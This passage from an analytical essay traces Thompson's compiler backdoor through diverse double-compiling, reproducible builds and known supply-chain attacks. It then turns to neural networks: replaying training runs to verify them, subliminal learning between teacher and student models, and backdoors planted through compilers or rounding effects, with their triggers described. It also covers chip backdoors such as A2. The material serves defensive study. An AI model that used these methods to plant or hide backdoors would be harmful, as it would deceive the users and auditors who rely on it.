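The title of Wheeler's dissertation describes the attack as "fully" countered, but not everyone agreed. When Wheeler announced the dissertation on a security mailing list in November 2009, Gadi Evron congratulated him but objected that the problem of trust extends beyond compilers, up and down the chain, until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler agreed that testers must trust some components, but denied that the faith was blind, since they had used a separate system to check the first one. He summed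 up his position as "trust, but verify". Evron replied that the process was still endless, because the testers now trusted the second system.

Wheeler later explained that he used "fully" in the dissertation's title because DDC gives people a practical way to verify independently that an executable corresponds to its source, and he saw the lack of one as the real problem. He did not mean that DDC removes the need for trust, which he thinks nobody can avoid. He also needed to distinguish the dissertation from his narrower 2005 paper.

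Evron is right that the check still relies on something testers have not verified, but Wheeler is right that this differs from relying on a single compiler, because an attacker now has to corrupt two systems in matching ways. Wheeler claims less certainty in the dissertation than its title suggests. Unless someone has proved that the trusted compiler and its environment are sound, he writes, passing the test is "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". Testers have to support the proof's assumptions with evidence about where the second compiler came from, who had access to it and what it shares with the first.

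## Reproducible builds, small starting binaries and where trust stops

Wheeler's trials of diverse double-compiling (DDC) on tcc and GCC failed at first because of details such as two uninitialized bytes and the name of a working directory. DDC can't produce a match until someone removes such accidental differences from the build, and neither can a simpler check that many more people now use, in which several parties build a program separately and compare the files. Both need reproducible builds. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) gives the usual definition, that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the same files, bit for bit.

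### Stray inputs

*Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) defines a "relevant input" as any information that can change the output of a build. The source code is one, but others get in unintentionally. The most common is the current time. If a build packs its results into an archive, the packing tool records when each file last changed, so the same build run a minute later produces a different archive. The tool also records the user's name and account number. Debugging information lists source files by their full paths, so the output also depends on which directory holds the source. A program that runs several tasks at once may also write the results in whatever order the tasks finish.

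Developers can either remove these inputs or record them so that other people can supply them again. Recording leaves a lot of work to the people who check the build, since they may have to find the right operating system and put the source in the right directory. The Go developers chose to remove the inputs. Each Go release now has a fixed time written in one of its source files, and the packing program stamps that time on every file instead of reading the clock. The developers had to keep one input, the secret key that Google uses to sign the compiler for Apple's computers. Those computers will not run the compiler without a digital signature, and Google cannot share the key, so the developers wrote a program that strips the signatures from two files and compares the rest.

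### Rebuilding what people install

When a Debian build machine produces a package, it saves a record of the software it used. A program called rebuilderd reads this record, sets up the same environment, builds the package again and compares the result with the file that Debian distributes.

A verifier has to compare the rebuilt package with the distributed file. A volunteer who builds a package twice at home and gets the same bits has shown that the package is reproducible, but an intruder on Debian's build machine could still have altered the official copy. The May report from Reproducible Builds (2026) calls this distinction essential, because only a comparison with the official packages can reveal a compromised build system.

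That month Debian also tightened its rules. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Its software now keeps a new package out of the next release if the rebuilders cannot reproduce it, and holds back updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers added that there would be exceptions, and unreproducible packages already in the collection can stay for now.

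Other collections of software vary widely. The Debian figures in the table below are Levsen's, from May 2026. The figures for Nix (another Linux distribution) and Docker (which packages programs with everything they need to run) come from research that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarized in February. Those for F-Droid, which distributes Android apps, and PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, come from research in the Reproducible Builds (2026) report for July.

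| Software | Share that matched bit for bit |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary 64-bit PCs | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, for the same PCs | 95.6% |
| Nix, more than 80,000 packages | over 90% |
| F-Droid, 18,904 app versions that matched when they came out | about 78% (83% would still build, and 94% of those matched) |
| PyPI, 12,180 popular releases | 15.4% or 19.1% of rebuilds, depending on the rebuilding tool |
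| Docker, a sample of 2,000 public projects | 2.7% of those that would build at all |

These studies used different methods, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Debian and PyPI is very large. Debian keeps a record of each build, while PyPI has no defined way to perform reproducible builds, as Cannon (2026) points out in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*. Many of the Python packages would pass a looser comparison. Using rules they wrote to discount harmless differences, the researchers could accept 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source matched. Anyone who relies on those figures also relies on the rules, because an attacker could try to hide a change in something the rules discount.

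The F-Droid study also found that missing dependencies (other software that an app needs) caused 76% of the build failures. An investigator who wants to check a release several years after an attack may therefore find that it no longer builds.

### When every rebuilder has the same compiler

Debian's rebuilders deliberately use the compiler listed in the build record. If an intruder has tampered with one build machine, that machine's file will differ from the others. But a backdoor in the compiler will affect every rebuilder's file in the same way, so comparing the files won't reveal it, however many rebuilders there are.

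Adding more rebuilders does not help, because they would all install the same corrupted compiler, and their copies of the login program would match the official package exactly. The compiler's own package would match too, since its record would list an earlier copy of the same corrupted compiler.

Debian runs a separate service that deliberately varies build conditions to detect stray inputs, and Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% of the next release's packages for PCs as passing. The service could not simply swap in an unrelated compiler, because the files would then differ for almost every package, whether or not it had been compromised.

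Two newer techniques also require users to trust the compiler. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus, whose work appears in the February report, run a compiler inside a special virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof along with the program. The proof shows that the stated compiler translated the stated source, so users don't have to repeat the build, but a corrupted compiler would also get a valid proof. Kettle, described in the May report, builds software in a protected area of a processor, which signs a record of the source, the tools and the result. Its users have to trust the processor's manufacturer as well as the compiler.

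### Building up from 357 bytes

Defenders could avoid inheriting a corrupted compiler by building their own, starting with a program small enough for a person to read in full. Programmers call software bootstrappable if every executable it depends on can be built from source.

The Linux distribution Guix has gone furthest in this direction. It used to start, as most distributions do, from ready-made executables, including a compiler and the standard Unix tools. These totaled about 250 MB, too much for anyone to realistically audit. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that a chain beginning with hex0-seed, a single 357-byte program, had replaced them.

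This program reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments, and writes the byte that each pair stands for. One line of its own source is:

```
58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments
```

Only the 58 has any effect. It becomes one byte, which an x86 processor treats as an instruction to take a value from its stack. The rest of the line is for human readers. The source and the executable are therefore two ways of writing the same numbers. hex0 can translate its own source, but nobody has to rely on it, because GNU Guix's manual shows how to get the same bytes with ordinary text tools, and a person could also do it on paper. At one byte a second, a person could read the seed in six minutes, while GCC 3.0.4's main file would take 217 working days.

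Each later program in the chain is a little more capable than the one that built it:

1. hex0 builds hex1 and hex2, which let programmers refer to places in a program by name instead of counting bytes.
2. With these, the chain builds a simple assembler called M0, and then a very small C compiler written in assembly language.
3. That compiler leads to M2-Planet, which handles a larger part of C.
4. M2-Planet builds Mes, whose Scheme interpreter is about 5,000 lines of simple C and runs a C compiler written in Scheme.
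5. The Mes compiler builds a patched copy of tcc, which in turn leads to GCC 2.95.3, then GCC 4.9.4, and eventually to the rest of the system, more than 22,000 packages in all.

Every translator in the chain is built from readable source, so a corrupted ancestor has no obvious way to compromise it, but the chain still depends on other software. When Guix announced it, a 25 MiB executable of another Scheme interpreter, Guile, still directed the building of the earliest packages. It is about 73,000 times the size of the seed, and a corrupted copy could alter files during the build. The builds also ran on an existing Linux kernel, and only on x86 processors. Someone also still has to read the source at each step, including old versions of GCC.

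Such a path is hard to maintain because developers of ordinary software keep adding build requirements that break it. GCC has required a C++ compiler to build since version 4.8, and the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. GCC added support for RISC-V, a newer type of processor, only after the switch to C++, so a volunteer had to add it to an older version.

Laurent Huberdeau's C compiler, pnut, can build itself and tcc starting from any standard Unix shell, according to the February report from Reproducible Builds. A shell takes far longer to read than a tiny seed binary, but testers could start from several shells with different histories and compare the results.

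### Go's chain of earlier releases

The Go developers always build the compiler with an earlier release. The chain goes back to Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox argues that this leaves nowhere to hide a backdoor, because the compiler never has to compile itself.

That is true for people who build the whole chain from Go 1.4, starting with a sound C compiler, but not for those who download last year's Go and use it to build this year's. A corrupted release could recognize its successor's source and pass the backdoor on, as Cox's own demonstration did from one build to the next. The rule matters because it makes building the full chain possible, but someone still has to build it.

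Somebody has. The programmer behind *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (2025), who does not work for Google, used a C compiler to build Go 1.4.3, used that to build 1.17.13, and used that to build 1.20.14. The programmer repeated this on two Linux systems, with both GCC and Clang as the C compiler, and got the same bytes every time. This is in effect DDC on the Go compiler, though GCC and Clang may share some history. An automated service that started from the result then reproduced all 2,672 toolchains Go had published since version 1.21. (A toolchain is the compiler and its companion tools for one version and one type of computer.)

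For most packages, Debian's rebuilders could not switch compilers and still expect identical output. Go's build allows this because it compiles the compiler's source three times, as in the compiler bootstrap test, and the choice of starting compiler should affect only the bytes of the first result. Making this work took years. For example, the developers had to copy Go's current sorting code into the source they give to the older compiler, so that tied items always come out in the same order.

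Google also builds every release on both a Linux machine and a Windows machine, and publishes it only if the two results match. Checking a release now takes little time. A log from January 2026 shows that an automatic rebuild of one release for all its supported systems took just over two hours (Go, 2026).

### Proof instead of a second compiler

A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof, checked by software, that it translates correctly. The best known is CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues. Its main theorem is, roughly, that any program it produces behaves in a way the source allows. In 2011, Regehr and three colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with random programs. They found wrong translations in every other compiler, but none in the verified part of CompCert after about six years of processor time.

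The theorem covers accidental errors, which DDC can miss when two compilers make the same mistake. But it does not close the gap Goerigk pointed out between a compiler's source and its executable. Leroy's team wrote CompCert in the language of a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. Software converts that code into OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the executable. A backdoor in the OCaml compiler could corrupt the CompCert executable while the theorem remained true.

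CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, goes further. Its developers compiled the compiler's own source inside a proof assistant, as a series of logical deductions. This produced machine code and a theorem that this particular machine code implements the compiler, so they didn't have to trust an unverified compiler to translate the source correctly.

A verified compiler still depends on the proof assistant, the mathematical description of the processor, and the processor itself. The proof assistant is itself a compiled program, and a corrupted one might accept a false theorem. The case for the proof is therefore stronger if unrelated software can check it, as ivy did for Wheeler's proofs. Few languages have a verified compiler, because the proofs take experts years. C has CompCert, which would be a good trusted compiler for DDC if it could compile the source in question.

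### Where real attackers got in

Most known attacks on the way software is built did not touch a compiler's executable. One example is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In March 2024 the programmer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged test files. The script that unpacked it and added it to the program was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that distributions download. The person who published those archives had spent about two years working to become one of the project's maintainers.

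The attack on SolarWinds, discovered in 2020, took place during the build. Wheeler cites an analysis by the security company CrowdStrike, which found a program it called SUNSPOT on SolarWinds' build machine. When the machine started compiling Orion, a network management tool, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with an altered copy and put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update.

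Induc, the Delphi virus of 2009, came closest to Thompson's attack. When an infected program ran on a computer with Delphi installed, the virus added itself to a standard library and recompiled the library. Delphi then built that library into every new program, and those programs carried the virus to other developers.

| Attack | Broken link | Result of a rebuild with the usual materials | Check that would have exposed it |
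|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | repository to release archive | a match, because rebuilders use the same archive | regenerating the archive from the repository |
| SolarWinds | source to executable, on one machine | a mismatch | a rebuild on a separate machine |
| Induc | the developer's installed tools | a match if the rebuilder's Delphi is also infected | a rebuild with a clean copy of Delphi |

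None of these checks was easy at the time. Release archives often contain generated files that are legitimately missing from the repository, so a difference between the two is not suspicious in itself. In December 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) described a new service by the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum that tries to regenerate such archives automatically. Even finding the right version of the repository can be difficult. The Reproducible Builds report for July 2026 describes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which version labels did not identify the right version for 15% of the packages. SolarWinds customers did not have Orion's source, so the company would have had to do the rebuild itself or appoint someone to do it.

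Diverse double-compiling (DDC) would not have exposed the XZ or SolarWinds attacks, because the compilers had not been tampered with. Outsiders could not have used it on Delphi, whose compiler source was secret.

Other attackers have targeted developers' tools by simpler means than Thompson's. Wheeler describes how the XcodeGhost attackers of 2015 persuaded developers to download a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, which put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps. In Operation ShadowHammer, disclosed in 2019, a one-line change to a programming tool made it use a malicious library in place of the real one. In September 2025, a self-copying program known as Shai-Hulud stole credentials from developers who publish on npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. The US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number of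 compromised packages at more than 500. This attack didn't involve compilation, and comparing the published packages with their repositories would probably have revealed the added code.

Cox concludes that "no one needs Ken's backdoor", because there are far easier ways to attack. Recent evidence supports this. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested whether 25 popular tools for installing packages would detect malicious code added by a compromised repository. Only two verified every package they downloaded.

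The record of attacks is biased, however, because it includes only those that somebody discovered. Freund found the XZ backdoor because of a half-second delay, and a well-made compiler backdoor might not cause one. Wheeler repeats one account of a full trusting trust attack outside Bell Labs. The programmer Mike Stute recalled spending 15 days on a misbehaving program before realizing that a former graduate student had altered the compiler to infect later versions of itself and to plant a secret password in the login program. Stute's memory is the only source for this account. Cox's remark also depends on how weak the other links are. As Debian and others strengthen them, the compiler becomes a more attractive target by comparison.

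### Thompson's moral, step by step

Thompson's moral was that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. He states it as obvious and doesn't spell out an argument, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. A computer runs the executable, which can do things that its source does not mention.
2. Reading the source reveals only what is in the source.
3. So no amount of source reading can show, on its own, that an executable is safe.
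4. Every other check uses tools, such as compilers, disassemblers and processors, that somebody else made and may have corrupted.
5. A check is trustworthy only if every tool it uses is trustworthy.
6. So people can trust only code that they created entirely themselves, along with all the tools they used.

Thompson's demonstration establishes the first three steps. The Guix chain shows that step 4 is also true, because even a builder who starts from 357 readable bytes relies on a kernel and a processor.

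DDC shows that step 5 is the mistake, because a check can be more reliable than any of the tools it uses. The programmer who built Go 1.4 with both GCC and Clang did not need to know that either compiler was clean, only that the two were unlikely to share a backdoor.

The conclusion also sets a standard nobody can meet. Thompson says he could have put the backdoor in the processor's microcode, so a person would have to make the processor as well as write every program.

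Wheeler answers that the problem was the lack of independent verification, not trust itself, which is also why he used the word "fully". He notes that Thompson's title is about trusting trust, not just trust. He considers it a waste of time to complain that people depend on others, since nobody grows all their own food or builds their own shelter from their own materials.

This is a good reply to step 5, but only if somebody does the verifying. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* says that reproducible builds and public records "mean nothing if no one is checking". Most people will never rebuild their own software and will have to rely on reports from those who do. Levsen asks his audience whether they want to put all their trust in him, and urges them to set up their own rebuilders. Debian (2026) now includes repro-threshold, an add-on for its package installer that lets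 users ask for agreement among several rebuilders instead of trusting one organization.

This kind of verification also can't show whether the people who wrote the code are trustworthy, which was part of Thompson's warning. He said to be especially distrustful of code from companies that employ people like him. The XZ attacker was a maintainer whom others had good reason to trust, and could have put the whole backdoor in the repository. Every rebuild would then have matched, and only someone who read and understood the code or noticed the slow logins could have caught it.

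### Below the software

All these methods end by comparing files, and processors have no equivalent test. A computer can quickly check whether two files are identical without damaging either. Even chips from the same production line differ physically, so inspectors have to decide which differences matter among billions of tiny parts. Wheeler suggests that electron microscopes might help, but examining a chip's inner layers generally destroys it, so the inspected chip can't then be used. Chips also often include designs licensed from other companies, and the license terms can legally bar even the chip's own designers and manufacturers from finding out what it is supposed to contain.

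Attackers can sabotage a chip with very small changes. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to do it by altering only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. They added no wires or transistors, so the chip would look normal under an ordinary microscope. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a processor with a backdoor that can need as little as one extra gate, the basic building block of a digital circuit. The gate collects a little electric charge whenever a nearby wire switches. The trigger is an unlikely sequence of instructions that makes the wire switch often enough to charge the gate fully. The payload then gives the attacker's program full control. A single employee at a chip factory could add the gate. Wheeler sees some hope in an X-ray method, reported in 2019, that may be able to map an entire chip without damaging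 it.

Until something like that becomes practical, anyone can at least build the same Go release on processors with different designs, such as x86 and ARM, and compare the results. A processor that tampered with the build would probably cause a mismatch. Google's two release machines would not catch tampering that affected x86 processors in general, because both use them. Even a match between unrelated processors is evidence only about what they did during the build. A chip with a backdoor like A2 could compile everything correctly and still give an attacker control later, when it ran the attacker's instructions.

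## How a trained neural network differs from a compiled program

Reproducible builds and diverse double-compiling (DDC) are useful because they tie an executable to source code, which people can read to find out what the program should do. A trained neural network is also a built artifact, but it has no source text that people can read to find out what it should do.

### How training sets the weights

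A neural network is a program that mostly multiplies and adds. It turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and repeats the multiplying and adding through many layers. A language model's input is text cut into short pieces called tokens, and its output is a score for each possible next token. The code that does this arithmetic is short and readable, but the network's behavior depends almost entirely on the weights, which nobody writes by hand.

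Training sets a neural network's weights. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts w × x. One training example pairs x = 2 with the answer 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2, which is too low, so the training program raises w to 1.8. Further steps raise it to 2.28, then to about 2.57, and eventually very close to 3. The number 3 appears nowhere in the example or in the training program.

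Real training does the same for every weight at once, starting from random values. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from the company Gensyn that is small by current standards, with 1.61 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. Each step used about 4.7 million tokens, so training took roughly 85,000 steps.

### A recipe in place of source code

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that together determine a trained model: the training code, the data, settings such as step size, the random numbers drawn during training, the supporting software and the hardware. This recipe takes the place of source code, and the weights take the place of the executable.

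| | Compiled program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| What people write or choose | source code | training code, data, settings, random numbers |
| What turns it into the artifact | a compiler | a training run |
| What the input specifies | how the program behaves | how to produce the weights |
| Two sound builds from the same input | different bytes, same behaviour | different weights, somewhat different behaviour |

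The comparison fails in the third row, because a network cannot correspond to its recipe as an executable corresponds to its source. The recipe contains examples and a procedure for learning from them, but no rule for inputs outside the examples. Someone who wants to know what the network does with a new input has to run it.

The nearest substitute for correspondence is a claim that these weights came from this recipe. Hatta argues that checking this claim is the only audit available, since nobody can read a trillion weights. A match in DDC is more informative, because everything reviewers learned from the source then also holds for the executable. Reviewers of a training recipe learn much less about behaviour. They can read the training code, but a person reading five tokens a second, day and night, would need about 2,500 years to get through OPEN-1B's data, and would still not know how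 the examples had shaped the network.

Donaghy and colleagues accept that verifying a training run does not remove a model's biases, but write that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That seems too strong, because the auditor can be certain which data the model was trained on but still has to test the model to find its biases. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on networks that learn by trial and reward, more carefully notes that exact replay does not certify a network's internal mechanism.

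Verifying that a model's weights came from the published training recipe rules out secret additions. If someone slips undisclosed data into the training run or edits the weights afterwards, rerunning the recipe will not reproduce those weights. A rebuild on a separate machine would have given SolarWinds roughly the same protection.

### Why a second training run does not match

Diverse double-compiling (DDC) uses a second compiler to produce a reference copy, but an independent second trainer cannot produce one for a neural network. Training with different random numbers starts from different weights, may present the data in a different order, and produces a different network. A verifier therefore has to repeat the original run exactly, with the same random numbers.

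Even that usually fails, because computers round numbers. A common 16-bit number format can store 65,504 but not 65,503. If a chip adds 65,504 and −65,504 first and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 gives 0. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training, split long sums among thousands of small units, and different GPU models split them differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a four-term sum whose true value is 0.002. One Nvidia GPU returns 0.0020 and another returns 0.

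Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so such differences build up. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained the same network on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and still got different weights. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites evidence that two such runs can produce "meaningfully different models".

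A verifier could accept weights that are close but not identical. An early scheme called proof-of-learning did this, but Srivastava and colleagues report that other researchers forged its proofs. Donaghy and colleagues say that such a check could also miss a backdoor, because an attacker needs only a few data points to insert one. The looser comparisons of Python packages had the same weakness.

### Repeating a training run exactly

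Repeating a training run exactly on the same hardware mostly requires fixing the order in which numbers are added. *DASH* (2026) reports that this is increasingly standard in industry, although it can cut training speed by up to 37.9%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic training with little performance overhead. Developers want repeatable runs mainly for debugging. An outside verifier may well have different chips, which makes the run harder to reproduce.

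Srivastava and colleagues made the training of small models reproducible across different GPUs. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records the direction of any rounding that could have gone either way. An auditor with a different GPU rounds the same way in those cases and gets identical weights. Both sides also keep hashes of the weights at regular intervals. If their final hashes differ, they do a binary search through the earlier ones to find where the disagreement began. With a hash for each of 85,000 steps, this would take about 17 comparisons, and a judge would only have to rerun the first step that differs.

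The OPEN-1B developers instead made every type of chip follow the same order and rounding rules. They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) every 100 steps. Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, so no ordinary auditor could repeat all of it. But anyone with a suitable home computer can replay a single step and compare the hash, and many auditors together could cover the whole run.

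This resembles Debian's network of rebuilders and has the same weak point. All the auditors use Gensyn's arithmetic library, which Donaghy and colleagues call proprietary, so a fault or backdoor in the library would reappear in every replay. Badash and colleagues provide part of a more independent check. They worked out by experiment how several Nvidia GPUs order and round their sums, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. Their method requires no changes from the trainer, but it covers only matrix multiplication.

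*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to fix the order of addition, because a sum calculated without intermediate rounding is the same in every order. Calculating sums this way normally takes a lot of computation, but the paper uses 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that the hardware's ordinary 24-digit binary sums could hold 99.2% of matrix results exactly in tests. The software identifies results that are certain to be exact and recalculates the others. Over 200 steps, an 8-billion-weight model trained identically on AMD and Nvidia chips. This comes closest to DDC, because if one maker's chip tampered with the calculation, its results would probably not match those from the other maker's chip.

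### Checking only part of the run

A verifier who cannot replay a full training run can check samples of it. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes hashes of the checkpoints before a random draw decides which segments the verifier will rerun. Suppose a run has 850 segments and the verifier replays 85. A trainer who faked half the segments will almost certainly get caught, but one who tampered with a single segment has a 90% chance of escaping. Sampling therefore works well against trainers who skip work but would probably miss a small, deliberate change.

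The checkpoints also have to contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (2026) lists the running averages that guide each update, the position in the data and in the training schedule, and the state of the random number generator. If a checkpoint leaves these out, someone can change the training while the visible weights still look plausible.

Replaying a training run to verify it requires showing the data and weights to the verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rival states could run the replay in a data centre both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the disclosure, because it certifies cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about the private inputs.

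Such proofs are still far too slow for training a large model from scratch. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report that a leading system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, 85,000 steps would take nearly two and a half years, and each training step of a language model requires far more computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation by covering only the fine-tuning (further training) of an existing model, and only for a small set of added weights called an adapter.

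| Method | What it checks | Scale | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | any step, on several kinds of chip | 1.61 billion weights, whole run | about 5 times slower than optimized training |
| CertiSum | identical training on AMD and Nvidia chips | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | 11.8–60.5% more time per step for larger inputs, up to 77.3% for smaller ones |
| Kaizen | a proof of each training step | VGG-11, an image network | about 15 minutes per step |
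| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | a proof of each adapter update | 2,048 tokens per step | 17–31 seconds per step, milliseconds to verify |
| zkLLMPoT | a proof of a finished model's score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main operations |

The last method is fast because it doesn't prove how the model was trained. The trainer commits to the weights, the auditor then picks test questions, and the proof shows that those weights achieve the claimed score. This stops the trainer from preparing a special model for the test. However, the method can easily miss a secret trigger because it only checks the model's answers to the test questions.

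*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) identifies two limits that would remain even if proofs of training took little computation. The verifier must make sure the numbers used as randomness in training were really generated at random, because a trainer can hide a backdoor in them. And a proof that the trainer followed a given training procedure offers little protection if the customer relies on the trainer's expertise to design that procedure.

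### What models pass on to their successors

A compiler backdoor survives because each compiler builds the next. Developers have started to use neural networks to build other networks too, often by training a new "student" model on the outputs of an existing "teacher", a technique called distillation. Models can also write training code. A backdoor in that code would be readable, but one in the teacher's outputs might not be.

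In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported an effect they named subliminal learning. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, it has four steps:

1. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
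4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than it did before, although a reviewer who read all its training data would have seen only numbers.

The original experiments found the effect when the teacher and student began as the same model, but not when they began from separate random weights. A mathematical argument supports this result. Giving the teacher a preference for cats changes its weights slightly, which also slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those numbers by changing its own weights in a similar direction, so it also picks up the preference. The argument does not cover a student with unrelated starting weights.

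Two papers from 2026 disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained an adapter of a suitable size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student answered "wolf" up to 50.4% of the time when the prompt opened with the same standard sentence as in training, but only 12.9% of the time without it. The untrained model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time.

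Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model called Pythia. They also tested the shared-start condition, using models that differed in one respect at a time. They counted the students that chose the animal more often than any of the comparison students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

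| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Typical rise in probability among those |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

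A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary, but in Pythia it accounts for most of the effect's strength. It mattered less in a second model family, OLMo, and when the student learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities. With that method, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This transfer is easier to explain, because the list includes probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues left those names out, much less of the preference passed to the student.

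Thompson's backdoor copied itself exactly, so the tenth compiler in a line would be as corrupt as the first. A trait that passes between neural networks through training data, by contrast, usually weakens and can also change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models sometimes pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. If, for illustration, each generation kept half the strength of the one before, about a thousandth of the original strength would remain after ten generations.

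The experiments also transmitted simple preferences, which anyone can discover by asking the model, rather than a trigger with a hidden payload. None of the teacher models did what a true counterpart to Thompson's attack would do, which is to detect when its output will train a successor and then write data that plants both the backdoor and the tendency to pass it on.

In one respect, though, leakage through data is harder to stop, because subliminal learning, unlike Thompson's backdoor, has no trigger that a change of wording could break. The obvious precaution is to generate the training data with an unrelated model, which resembles DDC's use of a second compiler. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces the transfer but doesn't reliably prevent it.

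### Compilers that alter networks

Networks also go through compilers in the ordinary sense, when a deep learning compiler turns a trained network into an executable that runs quickly on a particular chip. Thompson's problem applies here in its original form, because the uncompiled network defines what the executable should do.

In *ImpNet* (2022), which cites Thompson's lecture, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a backdoor to every network it compiled. The extra code checks the input for a pattern and replaces the network's answer if the pattern is present. In text, the trigger can be the spacing between seven uses of the word "and". With gaps of up to nine tokens there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns, and the one they chose did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The attack always worked and never changed an answer to a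 clean input. The backdoor is in neither the data nor the weights, so inspecting them cannot reveal it. ImpNet does not copy itself, so compiling the network again with a clean compiler removes the backdoor.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attack that does not need a corrupt compiler. Ordinary compilers rearrange sums to save time, which slightly changes the rounding. The attacker prepares weights that magnify this difference when a trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger has no effect, and four backdoor detectors did not detect the backdoor. After compilation, the trigger worked every time on six networks with three unmodified compilers. DDC could not expose this attack because the compiler's executable matches its source.

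A compiler can also change a network's answers by accident. *ProCerDCL* (2026) reproduces a bug in Torch-TensorRT, a compiler for Nvidia chips. The bug changed 52 of 10,000 answers from a network that recognizes handwritten digits. With the bug fixed, all 10,000 matched the original network's answers.

### Backdoored networks and opaque ones

Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found patterns that changed the model's answer after compilation. Nobody had planted these patterns, which they call "natural triggers". They exist because a network scores two answers almost equally for some inputs, so a rounding difference can change which answer it gives.

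A network is backdoored if somebody planted a trigger and a payload in it, and opaque if nobody can tell from its weights how it will behave. Practically every large network is opaque, and a few may also be backdoored. People sometimes use the same arguments about both problems, but not all of those arguments apply to both.

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tried, so it can miss both accidental faults and planted triggers, but a long run of clean tests is better evidence against accidental faults than against a planted trigger. This difference narrows when somebody searches for accidental faults, as Chen and colleagues did. Even networks with no planted backdoor have many adversarial examples, which are inputs where a tiny change produces a wrong answer, and an attacker who finds one can use it much like a planted trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors are worse because the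 holder of a secret key can make such a change to any input.

Comparing networks from two unconnected developers helps mainly against planted behaviour. The developers are unlikely to choose the same secret trigger, so a tester who came across one might expose it by comparing the networks' answers. But the developers may well train on similar data, and their networks can then make the same accidental mistakes, much as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

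Replay and proofs of training can detect only some backdoors. If somebody planted one by departing from the published recipe, an exact replay will not match. If the published data were poisoned from the start, the replay will match, and somebody still has to find the few bad examples among billions of tokens. Even when nobody has tampered with the recipe or the run, replay only reproduces the same opaque network, including any natural triggers.

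## Proofs that some neural network backdoors cannot be detected

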